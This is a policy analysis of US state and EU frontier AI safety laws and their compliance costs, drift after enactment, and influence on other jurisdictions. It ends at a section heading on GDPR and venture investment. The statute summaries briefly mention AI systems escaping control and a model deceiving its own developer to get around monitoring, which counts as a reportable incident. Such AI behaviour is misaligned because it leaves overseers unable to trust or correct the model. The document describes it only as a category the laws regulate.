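# Side effects of frontier AI safety laws: compliance costs, drift after enactment, and influence on laws elsewhere

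## The laws in question and the three side effects

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent a few very large harms: AI help in making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without supervision, and systems that escape their developer's control. As of October 2026, California, New York and Illinois each have such a law, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

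These laws also have three effects beyond those their sponsors were aiming for. Developers spend money and staff time on compliance. A law's reach can change after it passes, even though its text stays the same. And when one government passes a law, it can make others more or less likely to follow.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its day. That description is hard to enforce, so most legislators set a threshold based on the computation used in training. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California's SB 53, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning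 or reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as high.

The threshold is a total number of operations, not a rate, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of the laws, defines FLOPs as operations "per second". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the text of an earlier Californian bill, defines a computing cluster as one that can in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

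Compute has a practical advantage over any test of what a model can do because the developer knows the figure early. *Recital 112*, part of the EU Act's preamble reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. A company can therefore tell in advance that it will cross the line, and it then has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and, similarly, to favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

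Compute is still an imperfect proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's compute threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's legislators expected this kind of problem. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the EU's threshold "initial" and foresees adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve.

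The three states added a second test, based on revenue. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### What the laws require

| Law | Status | Who bears duties | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024; never in force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute; operators of large computing clusters; auditors | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | For developers, 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for later violations |
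| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more for those above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Framework and model reports as in SB 53, incident reports within 72 hours, registration and fees | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
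| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; also yearly independent audit, registration and fees | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Classification rules apply since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models; more for those above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | Training-data summary, copyright policy, technical documentation (with an exemption for open-source models below the upper tier); for the upper tier also risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

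SB 1047 is the only one of the five that directly regulated the decision to release a model. Before training began, a developer would have had to build in a way to carry out a full shutdown. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or something of comparable gravity. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, though only where the violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor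 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, critics had objected to the new liability, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks.

SB 53 came from the same senator, Scott Wiener, a year later. Legislative staff at the California Assembly described it as much narrower than its predecessor. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The statute lists ten such topics but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company chooses its own standards, but breaking its own framework violates the law. About every three months, the company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal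 use.

All three state laws set a high threshold for "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Reportable incidents are rarer than the word "incident" suggests, because most categories require that someone has already been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

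New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing a promise of changes. In her signing memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one close to SB 53, but some differences remain. New York requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners, and share the office's running costs among themselves. The office can write rules and consider reporting requirements beyond those in the statute, whereas California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the definitions.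 Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* added an outside audit, requiring each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the governor signed it on 6 July 2026; Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which also sets out the penalties, gives 7 July. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the framework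 and transparency rules, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. CSIS reports that drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE also contained third-party checks, which legislators removed before the final text.

The EU rules are structured differently. Under Article 53 of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article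 51* page. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Act covers a wider range of risks than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Its fines, set by Article 101, are also larger. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, while New York's attorney general could seek $3 million for a repeat violation.

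The statutes are the most reliable source for these provisions, because explainers and even legal databases carry old versions. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still lists a RAISE penalty of up to $10 million. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), has $1 million and $3 million. RAISE also originally had a $100 million compute-cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which has since been removed. Other errors come from reading too quickly. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that SB 53 makes large developers report incidents, but the statute requires this of every frontier developer, although its civil penalty applies only to large ones.

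### The three side effects

Compliance cost is what a developer spends or forgoes because of a law, beyond what it would have done anyway. Spending includes lawyers, auditors, registration fees and engineers' time. It is harder to see what a developer forgoes when it delays a release by a month or decides not to offer a product in one market.

Regulatory drift is a change in what a law covers or does while its text stays the same. Technology, agencies, courts and enforcement budgets can all cause it. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers more companies as training runs grow, but it covers fewer of the dangerous models if developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation. New York's rewriting of RAISE is not drift, since the legislature changed the text, but a new reporting rule from New York's office would be.

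A law can influence other jurisdictions through what political scientists call policy diffusion, the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. A law or bill can raise that chance by giving legislators elsewhere a text to borrow, or lower it by provoking backlash, meaning organised opposition that makes later laws harder to pass. In the United States, it can also prompt Congress to consider preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which is already the aim of federal bills and an executive order of December 2025.

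### What would have happened anyway

Measuring each of the three side effects requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the law. For example, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing and publishing safety frameworks. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of them spends $5.4 million a year on its framework and would have spent $5 million without SB 53. The law's compliance cost is then $400,000 a year, not the full $5.4 million. For a frontier developer that had no framework and would never have written one, the law accounts for the full cost.

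SB 53 still adds a small amount of work. A company must publish a justification within 30 days whenever it materially changes its framework. It also needs lawyers to review statements it used to publish as blog posts, because it can now be penalized for false or misleading ones. The law reduces some of this extra work by letting developers include the required model reports in the system cards they publish with new models.

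The company has also lost the freedom to drop or ignore its framework. That freedom was worth little if the company would have kept the framework anyway. But if it would have weakened the framework in 2027 to keep up with a competitor, the law's cost from then on is the full cost of maintaining the framework. The right baseline is therefore what the company would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Voluntary practice in the year before the law passed is only a guide.

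Voluntary practice may also not have been independent of the law. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and others joined later. By then, SB 1047 was before the California legislature and the EU was completing its AI Act. Companies may have adopted some voluntary practices to prepare for rules they expected, or to prevent them. Comparing SB 53 with what companies were already doing in 2025 gives a fair estimate of what one more statute added, but it probably understates the cost of the whole movement towards legislation.

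The added cost of each law also depends on which others already apply. A developer that already publishes a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois, so the added cost there comes mainly from registration, faster incident reports and the Illinois audit. Repealing New York's framework duty alone would save that developer very little, because California's would remain. Estimating the cost of each law as if it were the only one and then adding the estimates together would count the same framework three times.

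Drift is the difference between what the law covers now and what it covered on the day it passed. Whether that difference is a harm of legislating early depends on what rule would otherwise be in force now, which might be a better-informed law passed later or no law at all.

Influence is the hardest of the three side effects to establish, because governments that read the same news and hear from the same experts may pass similar laws without influencing one another. New York's legislature approved RAISE three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the Californian statute cannot explain why New York's bill passed, though it plainly shaped the final wording.

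The size of the side effects does not show whether the laws reduce the risk of catastrophe. A requirement to publish what a company already publishes is cheap, but for the same reason it may change little about how that company behaves. An expensive Illinois audit could uncover a serious failure or produce only paperwork. Companies bear compliance costs whatever a law achieves, but the law's spread to other places is welcome only if it does some good where it started.

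## What compliance costs a developer

A frontier AI safety law can cost a developer money through staff time, paperwork, testing, audits, penalties, lawsuits and delayed releases. Most published estimates count only staff time and testing, and those costs are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. A delayed release could cost those developers far more, but among the laws enacted so far, only the EU's explicitly lets a regulator keep a particular model off the market.

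### The parts of the cost

Written as a sum, a developer's compliance cost for one year is:

C = S + R + T + L + J + D

| Term | What it covers | Duties that drive it |
|---|---|---|
| S | One-off set-up, as a yearly share | Writing the first safety framework; building an internal channel for whistleblowers; first registration in New York and Illinois; the EU copyright policy |
| R | Recurring paperwork and staff | A report on each new model; framework updates; incident reports; California's summaries of risks from internal use; fees in New York and Illinois |
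| T | Testing and audits | The EU's model evaluations and security duties; Illinois's yearly audit from 2028 |
| L | Expected penalties and liability | Civil penalties in the three states; EU fines; lawsuits by whistleblowers |
| J | Work repeated for several jurisdictions | Different deadlines, forms and regulators |
| D | Losses from later releases | Any duty that a developer must finish before release; an order to keep a model off the market |

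Each term counts only what the law adds. Under the state laws, a developer that already tests its models thoroughly may have a T of zero until the Illinois audits begin.

The expected cost of a penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a developer had a 5% chance each year of paying the maximum for one violation of SB 53, its expected yearly cost would rise by $50,000. Under the EU Act, a company with €50 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, so a 1% chance of paying it would add €15 million. Both probabilities are invented. A developer that complies fully should pay neither fine, but it could misread an unclear rule and violate it. It can also spend more on lawyers and testing, which raises R and T but lowers L by making a violation less likely.

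Complying with several states' laws costs a developer less than the number of laws suggests, because it can reuse much of the work. It can use most of its Californian framework in New York and Illinois, and it can meet all three states' deadlines for most incident reports by working to the shortest, 72 hours. The total cost still rises, and Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that complying in several jurisdictions raises the share of an AI system's cost that goes on compliance. The added cost would be much larger if two laws contradicted each other, because the developer might then have to build different products or leave a market.

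### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a law adds $5 million a year to a developer's spending on staff, paperwork and tests. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the heaviest state duties begin, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

Now suppose that each developer is about to release a model that would add 10% to its revenue. The cost of a delay is:

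D = (weeks of delay ÷ 52) × yearly revenue the model would add

The larger developer expects an extra $5 billion a year, so losing one week of that money would cost it about $96 million, or 19 times what the compliance programme costs in a year.

| | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million programme as a share of revenue | 1% | 0.01% |
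| Cost of a one-week delay | About $1 million | About $96 million |
| Delay that costs as much as the yearly programme | About 5 weeks | About 9 hours |

Delay matters more to the larger developer because the cost of delay grows with revenue, while the cost of writing a report mostly does not. The smaller developer would lose more from the paperwork than from any delay shorter than five weeks.

The $96 million is a simplified estimate of lost revenue. The lost profit is smaller because the developer saves a week of the cost of running the model. Some of the revenue may also be delayed rather than lost. If the model would have earned $5 billion over one year and now earns the same amount a week later, the developer loses only the interest, which is about $10 million at 10% a year. It loses the full $96 million if a rival's next model ends the extra sales on the same date regardless of the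 delay. It could lose more if customers switch to a rival during the week and stay there.

Legal work does not delay a release if staff can do it while the model is still in training. For example, a report that takes six weeks to write causes no delay if staff start it six weeks before launch. Delays arise when a step cannot begin until the model is finished, or when the developer has to wait for someone outside the company.

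Even at the lower figure of $10 million, a one-week delay costs twice as much as a year of the compliance programme, so the most expensive laws for a large developer are those that can delay a release.

### Which laws can hold up a release

The vetoed SB 1047 could have done so, through its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Of the enacted laws, the EU AI Act goes furthest. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The Act does not require the Commission to approve each model in advance. The Article 93 power covers only the EU market. If a quarter of the extra revenue in the worked example came from the EU, a one-week hold there would cost about $24 million, assuming the developer still launched elsewhere.

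California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, but their laws could still delay a release. A large developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it releases the model, so a late report means postponing the launch or breaking the law. A developer may also promise in its own framework not to release a model until certain tests or safeguards are complete. The state can enforce that promise because breaking the framework violates the law.

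The penalties for releasing a model before complying are low compared with the cost of waiting. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a hundredth of what the larger developer in the example would lose in a week. A company that considered only the fine would release the model and pay, but in practice it would also have to consider its reputation, the chance that the state would count several violations, and the risk that a court would later hold the breach against it. The Illinois audit is less likely to delay a launch because it happens once a year and is not tied to any particular model.

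### Estimates of staff time and testing

The $5 million programme in the example is larger than most published estimates for a single model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the general-purpose model rules in Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. The Future Society, a non-profit that was then arguing for stricter rules, chose Parliament's draft because it was the most demanding version under negotiation, and treated the result as an upper bound.

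| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal tests | External tests | Documentation and quality management | Total (sum of the three) | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The figure for internal tests assumes that five people, in addition to the company's existing testing team, work full-time for three months on San Francisco salaries. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens their work by a third. For external tests, The Future Society asked experts and looked at prices in other regulated industries, because academics and non-profit groups were doing much of this work for less than the market price. It took the documentation figure largely from earlier research for the European Commission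 on a different set of AI rules.

The totals in euros are more useful than the percentages. To get the percentages, The Future Society divided compliance costs by the full investment needed to build a model, including buying chips and other hardware, which came to about €2 billion at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that rents its computing power, or reuses its chips for the next model, spends less on each model, so compliance is a larger share of its spending. The estimate leaves out penalties, repeated work, delay, and the cost of following SB 53's incident reporting and whistleblower rules, but it includes the cost of external testing that SB 53 does not require.

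American estimates tend to measure compliance in hours of work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared official figures for three rules with estimates from language models. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and asked how many hours each rule would take. Two of the rules came from California's privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other lets consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. The third was a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, to require quarterly reports from companies with advanced AI models or very large computing clusters.

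| Rule | Official estimate, first year (hours per company) | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials were systematically underestimating the burden. His results support this better for later years than for the first. California expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year once companies had set up their procedures, while ChatGPT's estimates ranged from 40 to 150 hours and the other two models' from 150 to 240. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimates overlapped with the official ones or fell below them, and Grok's was close to the official figure for the federal rule.

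The exercise cannot show who was right, because it included no record of what any company actually spent. The models' agreement is also weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text. Rinehart himself called the estimates "heroic" and offered them as a rough check.

The official figures have problems too. The Bureau expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, spread over between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours. With five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, which is close to Claude's estimate. Industry groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. But such estimates can be too high or too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more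 than 12 million hours.

Rinehart later used his method on a frontier law, asking leading language models in June 2025 to read New York's RAISE Act. The models' estimates, repeated in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), were 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work for a frontier developer in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $250 an hour, the highest blended rate that any model suggested in his study of the Californian bill, the first year would cost about $270,000 to $700,000. That is at most 0.14% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold.

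This estimate is closer to SB 53 than his others are, but it comes from models that were given the June 2025 text of RAISE, which New York later replaced with one based on SB 53. It also covers only working hours.

Rinehart's totals for the whole economy reach billions of dollars because they cover so many businesses. California's economists put the first-year cost of a risk assessment at $6,768 per business, or $354 million for all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law. A frontier law applies to very few companies. If ten of them each spent $700,000, the total would be $7 million.

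### The "17%" and "€400,000" figures for the EU AI Act

Two much larger figures often appear in discussions of the EU AI Act, but neither concerns frontier models. Both go back to a study for the European Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the cost of complying with the planned rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for particular sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets access to education.

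One estimate of compliance costs is based on an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Staff would spend about 343 hours a year on compliance, which at €32 an hour comes to €10,977. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time employee's time would add €18,300. The total of €29,277 is 17% of the development cost. This percentage compares a yearly cost with a one-off cost, so it does not mean that 17% of a company's AI budget goes on compliance.

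The 17% also assumes that the company was doing none of the required work already. When Renda and colleagues allowed for existing practice and for learning over time, their estimate for 2025 fell to €18,629, or 11%. But they left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, which could be large for a small company without its own legal staff.

The figure became well known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the center, presented the €31 billion as a calculation from the Commission's own assessment. It matches 17% of all the AI investment, about €182 billion, that Renda and colleagues forecast for the EU from 2021 to 2025. Several members of the study team objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the research institute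 that had led the work. They had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, which alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion, before any allowance for what companies already do.

Mueller also wrote that a small business with one high-risk product could have to pay up to €400,000. Renda and colleagues had estimated that a new quality management system (a company's formal procedures for controlling how it designs and checks its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thought Mueller had probably added the upper setup estimate and a year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. A company would pay this only if it had no such system, and it could then use the system for its other products.

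Mueller and Commission staff disagreed about what companies were already doing. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said he had deliberately included the cost of a quality management system in his figure. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one, and that including it would be "misleading". Both could be right, but about different companies. A medical device maker probably has such a system because other laws require it, whereas a new software company may have to pay for most of it.

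These qualifications often disappear when later authors repeat the numbers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) says that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some "AI systems and models" and add up to 17% to development costs. Marino and Lane repeated both figures in 2026. In March 2026, the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE published an article headed *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

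The 17% is far too high for a frontier model, because the cost of documenting a model does not rise in proportion to the cost of its chips. Applied to the €2 billion investment that The Future Society assumed at 10^26 FLOP, it gives about €340 million a year, whereas the organisation priced each task and arrived at €1.4 million. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules on training data or human oversight, which account for over a third of the €29,277.

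### The $600 billion claim

The largest figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argued in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate covers gains to the federal budget, not developers' spending on compliance.

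About $39 billion of Wagener's estimate comes from cheaper federal contracts. The government would spend roughly $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% productivity gain, which he expected contractors to pass on in lower prices.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He assumed the government would collect 17.3% of the additional output in tax and added up each year's revenue.

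This calculation credits preemption with the entire economic gain that Penn Wharton forecast from AI. The $561 billion would be right only if AI added nothing to economic output while state laws stayed in force. Wagener's own calculation for federal contracts assumes only a 20% change in adoption. If he had credited preemption with a fifth of the economic gain, the extra tax revenue would have been about $112 billion.

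Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated a total of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), using a different growth forecast and a productivity gain of 25%. The estimate for contracts then fell from $65 billion to $39 billion in the later version, while the estimate for tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the $600 billion is based on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate.

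The claim is also not specific to frontier laws. CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 covers all kinds of subjects and uses data last updated in July, before Newsom signed SB 53 in September. The argument about contradictory state rules may have some merit for companies that sell AI tools for hiring or insurance in many states, but it applies less well to three frontier laws with largely the same text.

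### What the laws cost governments

Governments also spend money on these laws. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that California's Department of Justice expected costs of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight posts, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists. The department said it could not cover this from its existing budget. Lawsuits would add about $1,000 per hour of court time.

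The estimate was for the July 2025 version of the bill, which gave the department more work than the final law does. Under that version, the attorney general would have received incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of yearly audits. The legislature later removed the audit requirement and directed the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations also listed $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that is part of the same bill but unrelated to supervising developers.

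Taxpayers cover the state's costs in California, but New York charges the running costs of its new office to the large developers the office oversees, adding to their compliance costs. If the office cost $2 million a year, the figure California's Department of Justice gave for its own work, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. That could be more than a developer spends on the law's paperwork.

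## Who bears the cost, and what it does to competition

A $5 million compliance programme would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million a year, but a negligible share of the largest developers' revenue. Critics of AI regulation argue that frontier laws will therefore protect the companies that already lead the market. California, New York and Illinois tried to prevent this with their $500 million revenue test.

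### How a fixed cost protects incumbents

A cost is fixed if it does not grow with sales. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used a simple model to show what such a cost does to new products. A developer launches a product if the revenue it expects, r, is higher than the cost of development, C₀. A law raises that cost to C₁ and may also reduce revenue by an amount Δ, for example by restricting targeted advertising. The developer now launches only if:

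r − Δ > C₁

Developers don't build a product if its expected revenue would have covered the old development cost but won't cover the new cost plus the revenue lost because of the law. If a law raises development costs from $1 million to $1.2 million and cuts revenue by $100,000, developers drop the products they had expected to bring in between $1 million and $1.3 million. They still build a product with expected revenue of $50 million, and it now has fewer competitors.

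An established company can profit from a law that costs it money. Suppose it spends $5 million a year on compliance and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. It gains overall if the law shifts more than $25 million a year in sales to it from weaker rivals. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.05% of sales.

Compliance costs grow somewhat with company size. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), an Amazon-funded survey of research, reports the initial costs of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. These ranged from $550,000 for smaller companies to $3 million for medium-sized ones, and averaged $15.8 million for Fortune 500 companies, which are among the largest in the United States. The largest companies probably paid the smallest share of their revenue.

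The revenue test in the state laws removes most of this problem for start-ups, because a frontier developer with revenue below the cutoff needs no safety framework or audit. The EU has no revenue test for its upper tier, so a young company such as France's Mistral would face the same list of duties as Google for any model above the EU's compute threshold.

### Staying just under a threshold

A developer that crosses $500 million in revenue takes on the full set of duties at once, which gives it a reason to stay just below that threshold. If the duties cost $5 million a year and the developer's profit margin is 20%, it needs another $25 million in revenue to earn the money back. It would be better off just under $500 million than anywhere between $500 million and $525 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in under a month. The states count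 the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

A developer could also avoid compliance costs by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations, but it would lose whatever the extra training would have added to the model. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with rules stricter than SB 53's at 0.07% of investment for a model of that size. Few developers would make that trade, though SB 1047's heavier duties would have given them more reason to.

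The harm from avoidance depends on how a developer stays below the computation threshold. If it trains a weaker model, customers lose some capability and the public faces less risk. If it finds a way to get the same capability from less computation, the public faces the same risk without the law's protections. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages, and in Europe the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to detect avoidance from public data because many leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use.

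### Customers, start-ups and open models

These laws can hurt companies that have no duties under them, but higher prices are the least likely form of harm. A developer's most profitable price depends on what customers will pay and what each one costs to serve, and a fixed compliance cost changes neither. Even if a developer with $50 billion in sales passed on the full cost of a $5 million compliance programme, a customer's $100 bill would rise by one cent.

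Delays and withdrawals matter more. A start-up that sells a legal research tool built on another company's model has to wait if that company postpones its next release. If the company does not offer the model in Europe, European start-ups lose access that their competitors elsewhere keep.

Many start-ups modify models that others have trained. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer only if it used enough computing power itself to cross the threshold, so fine-tuning someone else's frontier model does not normally bring a company under the law. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

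Developers of open models cannot take back the weights they publish or see what people do with them, so an order to withdraw a model would have little effect on existing copies. SB 1047 limited its shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, but critics still worried that the developer might be held responsible for harm caused by someone else's modified version. SB 53 requires much the same paperwork from open and closed developers. If a developer decided that publishing its weights was no longer worth the legal risk, universities and start-ups that run open models on their own machines would lose more than paying customers would, because those customers could still buy access.

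### The GDPR and app developers

The GDPR is the best measured example of a technology law's effect on competition. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and they must let people see and delete their data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law covers companies of every size, including those outside the EU that handle the data of people in the EU.

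Janßen and colleagues collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage.

It is much less certain that the GDPR caused the apps to disappear. Janßen and colleagues could not find a control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They took this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

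Kollnig and Binns proposed in their critique *Response* (University of Oxford, 2022) that Google's removal of outdated apps could explain why its store shrank around the time the GDPR took effect. Google began its first large clean-up in 2018, after letting outdated apps accumulate for ten years. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law took effect, much as it had been doing before.

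The critique is convincing about the apps that disappeared, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Of 650 German developers surveyed by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. But that comparison only rules out causes specific to Google, and something other than the new requirements may have discouraged developers on both platforms.

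### The GDPR and venture investment

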